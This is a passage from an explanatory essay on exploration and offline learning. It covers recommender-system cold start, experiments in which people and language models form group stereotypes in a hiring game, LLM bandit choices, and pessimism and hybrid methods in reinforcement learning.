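where the sum runs over $N$ past cases and the small term $\lambda I$ ensures that $H$ has an inverse. In Pinterest's UCB version, the score of a new case is

$$\text{prediction} + \alpha \sqrt{\phi(x)^\top H^{-1} \phi(x)}.$$

This bonus is almost the same as the one in the résumé study, but the network has learned the features instead of a researcher choosing them. Suppose the last layer produces only two numbers, (1, 0) for cookery videos and (0, 1) for woodworking, and the data contain 10,000 cookery cases and 25 woodworking cases. Leaving out $\lambda$, the square root is 0.01 for cookery and 0.2 for woodworking, so woodworking gets 20 times the bonus.

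The formula can also understate uncertainty. A cookery video that nobody has watched gets a tiny bonus because the network represents it in the same way as the other 10,000. If the video differs in some way that never mattered in the historical data, the last layer may have discarded that difference, in which case the bonus will be too small.

Pinterest departs from the theory by multiplying the bonus by $\sqrt{N}$, divided by a constant. Otherwise the bonus would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it would depend on the sample size engineers happened to use. With the change, rare kinds of content still get larger bonuses than common ones, but the overall amount of exploration no longer falls as data accumulate, which suits a site where new content arrives all the time.

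Thompson sampling can use the same formula, but it draws a random score with that spread instead of adding a bonus. In *From Prediction to Incrementality*, Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026) chose a closely related last-layer method for marketing messages on LinkedIn because it works with an already trained network. Their new policy raised the main measure of long-term value by 7.2 percent (p = 0.041). The policy also changed how LinkedIn estimated the effect of a message and how it divided messages among users, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from exploration.

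### Which kinds of exploration helped

Meta tried a different way to represent uncertainty on Facebook Reels. Jeon and colleagues added a small network, called an epinet, that takes five random numbers along with the usual information and adjusts the prediction. The predictions are meant to vary with the random numbers where data are scarce and agree where data are plentiful. Using one draw of the numbers at a time approximates Thompson sampling.

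In a five-day test with about 12 million users in each group, cold-start videos got 17 percent more impressions. Likes per impression also rose, and rose most for the videos with the fewest impressions. "Watch score", which mostly measures whether people finish a video or watch at least 20 seconds of it, improved least, although it was the outcome the epinet had learned to predict. The control system was greedy, but it also lacked the extra layers that Meta had added to the test system, so some of the gains may come from a better model rather than from exploration.

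Gudmundsson and colleagues added up the gains from separate launches on the part of Pinterest that recommends content related to what the user is viewing. Content is "under-explored" if it has attracted little engagement but hasn't been shown enough times to rule it out.

| Change | Engagement with all new content | Engagement with under-explored content |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pool of promising new content | +7.8% | +16.9% |
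| Better features for ranking | +5.6% | +18.5% |
| Better ranking model | +8.6% | +6.6% |
| Bonus based on impressions | +3.0% | +3.1% |
| Last-layer bonus, further gain | +5.8% | +5.3% |

The two bonuses together raised engagement with under-explored content by about 9 percent, half as much as the better features did. One feature improvement was to randomly hide past engagement data during training, so that the model had to rely more on the content itself. So part of the bias against new videos came from how Pinterest used its existing data, and the company could reduce that part without exploring. None of these figures measures total engagement, which the launches only had to avoid reducing.

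Who sees a new video can matter more than how many times it is shown. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, tested a filter on a large short-video platform at Google. It withholds a new video from users whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average. If 30 of a video's first 100 viewers were satisfied, the filter blocks users with a predicted chance of satisfaction below about 21 percent. With the filter, exploration used 20 percent fewer impressions, yet the number of videos that the main system could recommend grew by 10 percent. Two measures of user satisfaction rose by 40 and 50 percent. The researchers divided both users and videos between the test groups, so the larger catalogue is due to the filter and not to one group benefiting from the other's discoveries.

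*Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) compares ways of choosing the still image that represents a video. Undirected exploration, which picked at random among a few candidates, performed worse on every measure than always showing the image a model had chosen in advance. Thompson sampling performed better than the fixed choice, mainly on new uploads.

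Thompson sampling can waste impressions too. It often starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If the best existing item succeeds 5 percent of the time, the success rate drawn for a new item will beat it 95 percent of the time. Zhao (2026) points out in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* that results may take hours to reach the model on a platform like Roblox, a site for online games. The new item keeps winning until they do. Zhao proposes choosing the starting assumption so that a new item beats the current best with a fixed, low probability.

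Showing new videos to more people does not necessarily raise their engagement rate. *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) increased the distribution of cold-start videos at Meta by 36 percent by showing them first to people connected to the creator, but the engagement rate on those videos held steady.

### From videos to people

A user can swipe past a poor recommendation, while a failed loan harms both the borrower and the lender. Feedback on recommendations also arrives much faster. Meta retrained both models in its Reels test every hour, but a lender may wait months or years to learn whether someone repays.

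Video platforms and employers differ even more in how often they can repeat a choice. A platform can show one new video to 1,000 people and learn about that video. An employer usually hires an applicant once, and what it learns mostly helps it judge other people with similar features. A bonus based on impressions therefore has no real equivalent in hiring. The last-layer bonus does, but it depends on the network recognising similar applicants, which the network learned to do from people the employer had already chosen.

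Fast feedback is also less useful if it measures the wrong thing, which is another case of label bias. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that wanted to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a random group of users more videos in which celebrities urged them to go to bed. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the week of the campaign, and their engagement stayed higher for several weeks afterward.

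Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and had shown them too little of that content to correct the estimate. The campaign forced it to explore, and it then learned what kept these users watching and showed them more of it. If they are right, exploration changed the selection, corrected an estimate and improved the result by the platform's usual measure, but it also defeated the purpose of the campaign.

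The problem with ordinary tests does apply to decisions about people. Suppose a bank makes trial loans at half of its branches but retrains a single scoring model on the results from all of them. The exploring branches bear the extra defaults, while the other branches also benefit from the better model. To measure the benefit, the bank would need two models, each trained only on loans from its own group of branches.

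## Assigning jobs to groups: experiments with people and language models

An employer can form mistaken beliefs about groups even without a historical record to inherit them from. Psychologists have shown this with invented groups, about which nobody could already hold a prejudice. People who chose repeatedly among equally good groups came to believe that the groups differed, and so did a simulated learner that used Thompson sampling. In a similar game, language models separated the groups into different jobs more sharply than people did. A bonus for varied choices made the assignments much more even, but the evidence that it also corrects beliefs is weaker and comes only from people.

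### Four groups with the same success rate

Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had online participants start a small business in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, they picked a helper from one of four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and earned one cent if that person helped. Each person had a 90 percent chance of helping, whatever their group. At the end, participants estimated how often each group would help them in 100 attempts.

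The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions. In the main comparison, some people chose their own helpers while others met ten people from each group in an order set by the program. Those who chose went to their favourite group 22 times on average and to their least favourite five times. The second experiment, with 2,005 participants, added people who watched a replay of someone else's game. The correct answer was always 90, and the table shows the average estimates, with the groups ranked separately for each participant.

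| How participants met the groups | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice, first experiment | 86 | 67 | 57 | 42 |
| At random, first experiment | 93 | 88 | 83 | 76 |
| Own choice, second experiment | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| Replay of another person's game | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
| Replay with the results in a different order | 91 | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| At random, second experiment | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |

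Ranking the groups exaggerates their differences, because one always comes out ahead by luck. If someone met ten people from each group and reported exactly what happened, the gap between the best and worst groups would average about 18 points. Participants who met the groups at random reported gaps of 17 and 22 points, so they showed little sign of bias. Those who chose for themselves reported gaps of 44 and 32 points.

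In the replays, people who only watched another participant's choices and results reported a gap of 35 points, so the uneven sample was enough to produce the gap, and the feeling of being in control can't have caused it. Changing the order of the results reduced the differences slightly, which fits the idea that early successes and failures matter because they steer later choices.

### How the error survives Thompson sampling

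Bai et al. also simulated 50 games in which Thompson sampling made the choices. The learner had no prejudice and a perfect memory, and the groups were equally easy to find. It also explored, unlike the greedy firms in Komiyama and Noda's labour market. It still concentrated on one group in each game and ended with lower estimates for the others. A learner that chose at random got more accurate estimates.

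Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and both succeed 90 percent of the time. The learner starts with every success rate equally likely, so its estimate for a group is

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{tries} + 2}.$$

After 20 rounds, A has succeeded in 17 of 18 tries and B in one of two. The estimated success rates are 90 percent for A and 50 percent for B. Thompson sampling now picks B about 4 percent of the time. The learner has roughly an even chance of not trying B again in the remaining 20 rounds, in which case its estimate for B will stay at 50 percent.

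The learner's regret is zero because both groups actually succeed 90 percent of the time, so either choice is equally good. If A had succeeded in only 11 of its 18 tries, the learner would have picked B in about 36 percent of rounds and soon learned how good B was. Thompson sampling tests a doubtful option often when the current favourite is mediocre, and rarely when the favourite is excellent. That is sensible if the goal is reward, but it leaves estimates wrong wherever correcting them wouldn't increase it.

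The learner can underestimate a group even without bad luck, because it starts with an estimate of 50 percent for any group it has never tried, which is 40 points too low. Some of the error in the simulations therefore comes from this starting assumption, which makes untried groups look worse than any group with a few successes. If all groups succeeded only 10 percent of the time, the same assumption would favour untried groups instead, as it does for new items on platforms like Roblox.

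The length of the game also matters. In the example, the learner would wait about 30 rounds on average before trying B again, and each success would shorten the wait for the next trial. Over several hundred rounds, most of the error would disappear, whereas a greedy learner would never correct it. But few managers make several hundred hires, so the first 40 rounds may be more realistic.

When the groups in the game actually differed, with success rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90 percent, the simulated learner and the participants usually found the best one. Their estimates for that group were fairly accurate, but their estimates for the groups they had tried least were still wrong.

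### One good custodian

Real stereotypes are more specific than a ranking of groups from good to bad. To see how such stereotypes might form, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske turned the game into a hiring task in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. Their 1,310 participants filled 40 vacancies from a list of 20 jobs, which were of four types, based on how much trustworthiness and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on trustworthiness only, and janitors on neither. Every candidate had a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

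Participants generalised from one job to similar ones. If a Reku did well as a custodian, some people then hired Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers without trying anyone else. A single lucky hire could therefore determine which group got a whole type of job. Participants who made their own choices later rated the groups as more different in trustworthiness and competence than participants who had watched the mayor hire at random.

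In a further experiment with 807 people, Bai and colleagues tried three ways to increase exploration. They paid a bonus for hiring from groups that a participant had seldom tried, lowered everyone's chance of success, or made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time. All three made hiring more even, by 0.39, 0.40 and 0.32 on the researchers' measure. In the main experiment, the difference between choosing whom to hire and watching random hires was 0.48.

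The group ratings also moved closer together, though less reliably. With the bonus, the average distance between them fell by 0.34 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.60). Lowering the success rate had the largest effect, a drop of 0.69, but part of that may come from people who saw mostly failures and thought poorly of every group. Exploration changed choices and made beliefs somewhat more accurate here, but it couldn't have improved the hires, because all candidates were equally good.

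### Language models as hiring consultants

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave the hiring game to 16 language models. The prompt described the city, the groups and the jobs, and asked the model to make as many good hires as possible. After each choice, the model was told whether it had earned a point. The model's weights did not change during the game, as they would if it explored during training, so it could learn only from the text of the conversation. Each model played 30 games with a prompt that asked for a direct answer and 30 with one that asked it to reason first, except for two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which played only with their usual reasoning.

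The researchers measured how far each group ended up in one type of job. For group $g$ in game $r$, let $p_j$ be the share of its jobs that are of type $j$. The stratification index is

$$\text{SI} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\,2 - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[H(p_{g,r})\big]\Big], \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j \log_2 p_j .$$

$H$ is 2 when a group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types and 0 when they are all of one type, so the index runs from 0 for even assignments to 2 for complete separation. Random hiring scores 0.25 instead of 0 because a group that gets about ten jobs rarely gets an even mix.

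| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct answers | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

An index of 1.39 is what one would see if each group got almost nine-tenths of its jobs in a single type.

Within each family of models, the newer and larger ones stratified more. With direct answers, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did well on BBQ, a standard test of whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes, tended to do worse here. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw sharper conclusions from earlier results. However, the comparison favors the older models. Haiku's score must have been below 0.23, which is about what random hiring would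 produce, so it may have seemed fair because it made little use of the feedback.

Most of the bias arose during the games. A group that got the doctors' jobs in one game might get the janitors' jobs in the next, and for most models these patterns varied between games at least as much as they did between people. Wu and colleagues also gave each model 400 separate vacancies without feedback. The index was between 0.03 and 0.23, whereas chance alone would produce only about 0.02 if the groups got similar numbers of jobs. Because all the scores are below 0.25, Wu and colleagues take them as proof that the models had no initial leanings, but that benchmark is for games of 40 hires. Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly, had the highest score, and its assignments also varied least from game to game, so some of its stratification may come from associations with the invented names.

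Real group names had a much stronger effect. When the candidates were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian and the game used jobs that people stereotypically link to those groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 1.21 and 1.52. This time the pattern was similar in every game, so it came mostly from the training data rather than early luck. The results for invented groups show that feedback alone can produce a bias, but not how much it would add to the stereotypes a model already has.

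### Attempts to make the models explore

Wu and colleagues tried a long list of changes to the game and the prompt. Asking the models to reason first usually lowered the index a little, often by too little to rule out chance. The other main results were:

| Change | Effect on the stratification index |
|---|---|
| More random output (temperature 1.5) | Qwen 2.5 72B fell to 0.91; no significant change in three other models |
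| Success rate of 10 percent | Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 with direct answers and 0.31 when reasoning first |
| A different success rate for each job, from 6 to 87 percent | GPT-4o scored 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 when reasoning first |
| Candidates' age and education added | Average fall of 0.70 |
| Candidates' hair colour and tattoo shape added | Average fall of 0.42 |
| Bonus for varied hiring | Below 0.25 for nearly all models except Gemini |

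Higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, but it adds little exploration if the model already gives one group nearly all the probability. A low success rate works, as in the simulations, because no group does well enough to settle on. Employers can't make candidates fail more often, but Bai and colleagues suggest that harder assessments could have a similar effect.

The tests with extra information used a different task, placing refugees in Canadian cities. Without the extra information, the models stratified strongly on this task too, with an average index of 1.13. The added details let a model attribute a success to something other than ethnicity. Given people's age and education, most models came close to random assignment, but Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7. Real applications contain far more than a group name, so the basic game probably overstates how much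 a model would stratify in practice.

Wu and colleagues also tried four additions to the prompt. They asked the model to be fair, told it that it valued equality and fairness, or described the city as one that valued diversity. These worked for some models but not nearly as well as the fourth, a bonus that the mayor paid on top of the point for a successful hire. The bonus was

$$\frac{1}{1+n},$$

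where $n$ is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that type of job. The first hire earned a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third.

This bonus is part of the score, whereas a UCB bonus only guides the choice. With ten vacancies of each type, a consultant who gave each type of job to a single group would collect about 12 bonus points over the whole game, and one who rotated the groups about 27. If a model had already hired three people from one group for a type of job and none from another, the second group would be the better choice unless its chance of success was at least 75 percentage points lower. The models could therefore earn the most by rotating the groups, whatever they had learned about each one.

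The scores suggest that the models did rotate the groups among the jobs. Random assignment gives an index of 0.25, and most models scored lower, which means their assignments were more even than chance. Most models also assigned jobs more evenly than people offered the same bonus. The index measures only who gets which job, so it can't show whether the models also came to rate the groups as equal.

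The bonus can also make results worse. In a version of the game where each group really was best suited to one type of job, it lowered the success rate by drawing the models away from correct matches. Before using such a bonus, an employer would have to know that the groups were equal, or be willing to accept a lower success rate in exchange for variety. Bai and colleagues add that rewarding demographic diversity may meet resistance within institutions, and it would raise the same legal questions as a résumé model that uses race.

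Better exploration would have helped the models find real differences between groups, but only a little. Wu and colleagues tested a version in which each group had success rates of 90, 85, 80 and 75 percent in the four types of job, in a different order for each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3 percent of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2 percent after 80, hardly better than guessing. The task is nearly impossible, because a game this short has too few hires to tell a success rate of 90 percent from one of 85. Even a consultant who tried every group equally often in every type of job, and then named the one with the best record, would be right only about 33 percent of the time after 40 rounds and 39 percent after 80.

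### Option names that discourage exploration

The invented group names were meant to carry no information. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested language models on options whose names do seem informative. The models chose repeatedly among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Some games used random strings as names. Others used ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", words with a positive or negative tone, or descriptions from which a model could guess the reward, such as fertile and barren land in a farming game. These meaningful names either matched the rewards or were made misleading by swapping the names of the best and worst options.

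The table gives regret in a game about recommending clothes, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB1, which ignores names, scored 0.15.

| Model | Random strings | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Descriptions, helpful | Descriptions, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
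| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Rewards did not vary randomly in these games, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one. With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst option every time. Gemini mostly explored enough to avoid this, but it too relied on the names when they described clothes. Austin and colleagues ran only ten games per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, though the largest are very unlikely to be.

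The models also generally explored much more when the researchers changed the average rewards to −25, −50 and −75, keeping the differences between the options the same. Austin and colleagues think the models expect rewards to be positive, as they usually are in the training text. If a model expects about zero from an untried option, that option looks worse than a known reward of 50 but better than a known reward of −50. Similarly, the starting assumption in the simulated helper game discouraged exploration when success was common.

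Austin and colleagues then added a warning that the names might be misleading. The warning alone increased exploration only slightly, but when they also told the models to make sure to explore, the models tried clearly more of the options. Both versions of the prompt usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, though the size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks. So whoever writes the prompt needs some idea of how reliable the names are before deciding whether to ask for exploration.

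## Decisions over many steps, where the record never reaches some states

In most of the cases so far, a decision had little effect on what the learner faced next. But when a doctor treats a patient for several days, today's drug changes the patient's condition tomorrow. Reinforcement learning deals with such sequences of decisions. In each *state*, such as the patient's current condition, the learner takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its value is the average total reward it earns.

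If nobody tries an option, the record shows neither its immediate outcome nor what would happen after later choices that followed it. For example, if no doctor ever gave a certain drug on the first day, the hospital's files contain nothing about how patients who had taken it would respond to other treatments on the second day.

### When the record is enough

There is still a strong case for offline learning here. Learning by trial and error can take millions to billions of interactions (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*). That is feasible in a computer game, but expensive and risky in medicine or driving, where health records and recordings of human drivers are plentiful. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that existing data can be preferable even where new trials are possible, because a model of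 a complex field needs a lot of data to generalise.

If past decisions were mostly good, the learner doesn't need to know how they turned out. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the method of copying the most common past choice. If past decision-makers picked the best option 80 percent of the time and the record contains 50 choices, the expected loss from this method is below 0.00002 by the paper's formula, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. But if the best option made up less than half of past choices, the method can fail completely, no matter how long the record is.

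### How errors compound

To improve on past decisions, a learner has to estimate what each action is worth. The standard method works backwards from the last step. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the estimated immediate reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ for the state that follows. The estimated total reward is then

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\right],$$

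where the second term assumes that the learner will take the best-looking action from then on.

Taking the maximum of several estimates turns random errors into an upward bias. Suppose every action earns nothing, and each estimate of an immediate reward is right on average but has a standard error of 1 point. With two actions per state, the higher of the two estimates is on average 0.56 points too high. Over 20 steps, these errors add up to about 11 points. With ten actions per state, the total would be about 31 points.

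The errors are largest where data are scarce. In an example by Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best option always earns 0.5, while each of the others earns 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If one of these others was tried only once in the record and that try earned 1, its average is 1 and it looks best. The researchers prove that for any record of at least 500 cases, there are problems in which picking the option with the highest average loses almost 0.3 per decision, even though over 90 percent of the record concerns the best option.

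A greedy online learner would soon correct such a lucky estimate. An offline learner sees no further results, so neither its overestimates nor its underestimates get corrected, and choosing the highest estimate favours the overestimates. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the resulting errors "irrecoverable". According to *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026), a more powerful model doesn't solve the problem.

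### Pessimism

The usual remedy is to distrust whatever the record barely covers. *Pessimism* subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, where UCB would add a bonus. Jin and colleagues note that the same function can serve for both, with its sign flipped. In the version by Rashidinejad and colleagues for a single step, the learner picks the option with the highest

$$\hat r(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KN)}{2N(a)}},$$

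where $K$ is the number of options, $N$ the number of cases in the record and $N(a)$ the number for option $a$. An option with no cases gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1.

Take options A and B from the beginning, with 200 successes in 1,000 tries and none in 8, and add an option E that succeeded in its only try:

| Option | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
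| B | 0.00 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| E | 1.00 | 2.09 | −1.09 |

An offline learner that trusted the averages would choose E because of one lucky case. The pessimistic learner chooses A, which is safe but worse than B, whose true success rate was 25 percent. B would need about 330 tries at that rate before its lower bound exceeded A's, but it has had only eight and will get no more without exploration.

The penalty also lowers the scores of people with rare features. If the résumé model of Li and colleagues subtracted its bonus instead of adding it, an applicant with a feature shared by 5 percent of interviewees would need an estimated chance of being hired almost 16 percentage points higher to outrank an applicant without it. Pessimism can therefore improve results even though it makes the scores of rare options less accurate by deliberately setting them too low.

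When there are many steps, the learner works backwards and subtracts a penalty at each step, so a plan that passes through several poorly documented states loses value at each one.

### Competing with any policy the record covers

The guarantee for a single step holds if every true reward lies within one penalty of its estimate. The option the learner picks is then worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as A's lower bound. A's lower bound is at most two penalties below A's true reward, so the learner's choice can be at most 0.13 worse than A. The same argument applied to B shows only that the choice can be at most 1.48 worse than B, which is no guarantee because rewards run from 0 to 1.

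Jin and colleagues prove the equivalent for $H$ steps. If $b_h$ is the penalty at step $h$ and $\pi^*$ the best policy, then with high probability

$$\text{loss} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[b_h(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The expectation covers only the states and actions that the best policy would visit, so bad decisions elsewhere in the record do no harm. The learner can therefore outperform the people who produced the data, if they sometimes took the right actions. Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no other offline method can do much better in the worst case. Recent theoretical work has widely adopted pessimism, according to *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026).

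Rashidinejad and colleagues measure how well a record covers a policy $\pi$ with a coverage coefficient,

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of the policy's decisions that consist of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of such decisions in the record. (Both shares give less weight to later steps.) The coefficient is 1 if the record came from the policy itself, and infinite if the policy ever does something the record doesn't contain.

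Suppose a clinic has 10,000 past cases of a disease, and 10 percent of its patients have a rare form. It compares a policy of giving everyone drug 1 with a policy of giving drug 2 to the rare patients:

| Patients and drug | Record | Drug 1 for all | Drug 2 for rare patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common form, drug 1 | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Common form, drug 2 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare form, drug 1 | 9.9% | 10% | 0% |
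| Rare form, drug 2 | 0.1% | 0% | 10% |
| **Coverage coefficient** | | **1.06** | **100** |

The second policy has a coefficient of 100 because 10 percent is 100 times 0.1 percent. The guaranteed bound on the loss relative to a policy is of order $\sqrt{C^\pi/N}$, leaving out logarithms and factors for the numbers of states and steps, so the clinic would need roughly 100 times as many records to get the same guarantee for the second policy.

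The clinic has only ten cases of rare patients who took drug 2. If the penalty formula above is applied to the 1,000 rare patients, a pessimistic learner would reject drug 2 unless its recovery rate in those ten cases was at least 58 percentage points higher than drug 1's. This rule protects rare patients from a drug that only looked good in a few cases, but it also keeps them on drug 1 if drug 2 is in fact better.

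### A chain of twenty steps

A record can also lack data from the states that matter. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each. One action leads to the next step and the other ends the attempt. Completing all 20 steps earns a reward of 1, and any other outcome earns 0. The correct action at each step is fixed but unknown in advance.

If every past attempt ended at step 5, the record shows the right actions for the first four steps and, by elimination, for the fifth. It contains nothing about the other 15 steps. Those steps allow 32,768 combinations of actions, which all fit the data equally well, so an offline learner has one chance in 32,768 of guessing the right one. More attempts that ended at step 5 wouldn't improve its odds.

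Suppose that quitting at the start earns a guaranteed 0.05, and the record shows this. A pessimistic learner will quit, which is the right decision if it has only one attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, quitting every time earns 50, whereas a learner that explored from step 6 onwards would fail at most 15 times and earn at least 985.

Exploration has to be systematic to achieve this. Someone who starts without a record and acts at random succeeds about once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or once in a million. Epsilon-greedy can be even worse. All its estimates are zero before the first success, so it may break ties by always taking the first action on the list. If that action is wrong at ten of the steps and ε is 10 percent, the chance that it deviates at exactly those ten steps is about one in 17 trillion.

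A systematic learner repeats the actions it knows are right until it reaches a step it doesn't know, then tries one of the two actions there. If the attempt ends, the other action must be right. Each step can cause at most one failure, so even without a record the learner succeeds by its 21st attempt, and on average by its 11th. An exploration bonus on untried actions can produce this behaviour, because the backwards calculation passes the bonus on to the earlier steps that lead to them.

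This works only because a failed attempt shows the learner which step it got wrong. If every attempt lasted all 20 steps and the learner found out only at the end whether it had made a mistake somewhere, it would have to try the combinations one by one, which would take about 524,000 attempts on average.

### When even the best fixed record fails

A record designed in advance for the 20-step task would include both actions at every step, and those 40 entries would be enough to find the whole solution. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) proves that a well-designed record isn't always enough.

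The proof makes assumptions that favor the offline learner. A helper who knows all the problems that might arise chooses which states and actions to record. The learner then sees the exact rewards and transition probabilities there, as if it had unlimited data. It also knows that the value of each action is a weighted sum of known features. Even so, the number of entries it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. With 21 features, and rewards that count 1 percent less for each step of delay, Zanette's formula gives more than 70 billion entries, while an online learner can solve the same problem with 21 trials.

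The difference comes from being able to choose a trial after seeing the results of earlier ones. In Zanette's construction, one tiny region of the possible actions may or may not contain a reward. Other actions earn nothing, but the states they lead to reveal where the region is. An online learner uses 20 trials to locate the region and one more to check it for the reward. A fixed record can include the same first 20 trials, but its designer has to choose the last one before seeing their results, and so doesn't know which region to check.

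This is a constructed worst case. In a similar problem with linear values and a fixed number of steps $H$, a learner with exact data needs only one entry per feature and step. The theorem shows that a fixed record can fail even under ideal conditions, but it doesn't show how often real records fail this badly.

### The limits of exploration

An exploring learner can also get stuck if it earns a bonus for observing noise that it can never learn to predict. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 1 for every step on which it can't predict what it will see next, and one room has a television showing random static. With 20 steps left, the robot can collect 20 points by watching the screen, so it will ignore a reward of 10 at the end of the corridor. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

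A bonus based on counts doesn't help if the robot counts every new pattern of static as a new state. The problem is worse than in a one-step choice such as the tax audits, because the backwards calculation raises the value of every step that leads to the television. The robot may then cross the whole building to reach it.

Safety is often the greater obstacle. The systematic learner in the 20-step task fails ten times on average before it succeeds. Ten failures are harmless in a game but unacceptable if each one crashes a car or kills a patient. Zanette notes that a human or a safe controller may need to supervise data collection to keep it safe. Supervision reduces the danger but also limits which states the data can cover.

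Exploration can also require too much computation. With many states, the learner has to search for the policy that would be best under the most optimistic assumptions the data allow. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, point out that for many methods with good guarantees, nobody knows how to do this search efficiently.

### Starting from a record and adding new data

Song and colleagues avoid that search by combining a record with new trials. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, fits a value estimate to the data, follows the policy that the estimate ranks highest, and then refits the estimate to the old and new data together. It uses no exploration bonus. If the estimate is too high in states that the policy reaches, the new data correct it. Once the estimate is accurate in those states and on the record, the policy must be at least as good as any policy the record covers.

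The old data have to stay in the training set throughout. In one experiment, Hy-Q started with 500,000 old samples and added up to 25 million new ones. Pooling all the samples would eventually have reduced the old ones to 2 percent of the total, and the model could have lost what it had learned from them. Hy-Q therefore uses a fixed, substantial amount of old data in every update.

That experiment used a harder version of the 20-step task, with 100 steps and ten actions at each, so random play succeeds once in $10^{100}$ attempts. The learner also had to infer its state from complicated observations. Song and colleagues made two records, one of nearly perfect attempts and one of states from the successful path with an action chosen at random in each. In the second record, the right action makes up a tenth of the data in each state, so the coverage coefficient of the best policy is 10, although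 nobody could succeed by copying that record.

Hy-Q solved the task with both records, using a fifth to a tenth as many samples as the best online method. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic method, succeeded with the first record but failed with the second. Every action was equally common in the second record, so CQL's penalty didn't distinguish between them.

The researchers also ran tests in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which players must complete long sequences of moves before they score. They mixed data from an expert program, which scored about 6,400 points, with data from random play.

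| Method | Expert data only | 80% expert | 50% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the record | competitive | competitive | failed |
| CQL | failed | failed | failed |
| Earlier hybrid method | good | worse | failed |
| Hy-Q | good | good | good |

The two offline methods, copying and CQL, had 1 million samples from the record, while the hybrid methods had only 100,000. Hy-Q also learned about ten times faster than an online method designed to explore this game. But the researchers had used that online method to train the expert, so the speedup doesn't count the exploration that produced the good half of the record.

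Like pessimism, Hy-Q is guaranteed to match only policies that the record covers. It explores by following its own overestimates, so it may never try an uncovered option if its estimate for that option is too low.

*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) presents an algorithm that directs new trials to gaps in the record. It searches for the policies that would add the most information where the record is thin, and ignores gaps that matter only to policies already shown to be poor. The paper illustrates the benefit with an example in which the learner passes through one of two states. In the first, the actions are nearly equal and so hard to tell apart, but the record has plenty of data on all of them. In the second, a few tries of each of the three actions would reveal the best, but the record contains only one of them.

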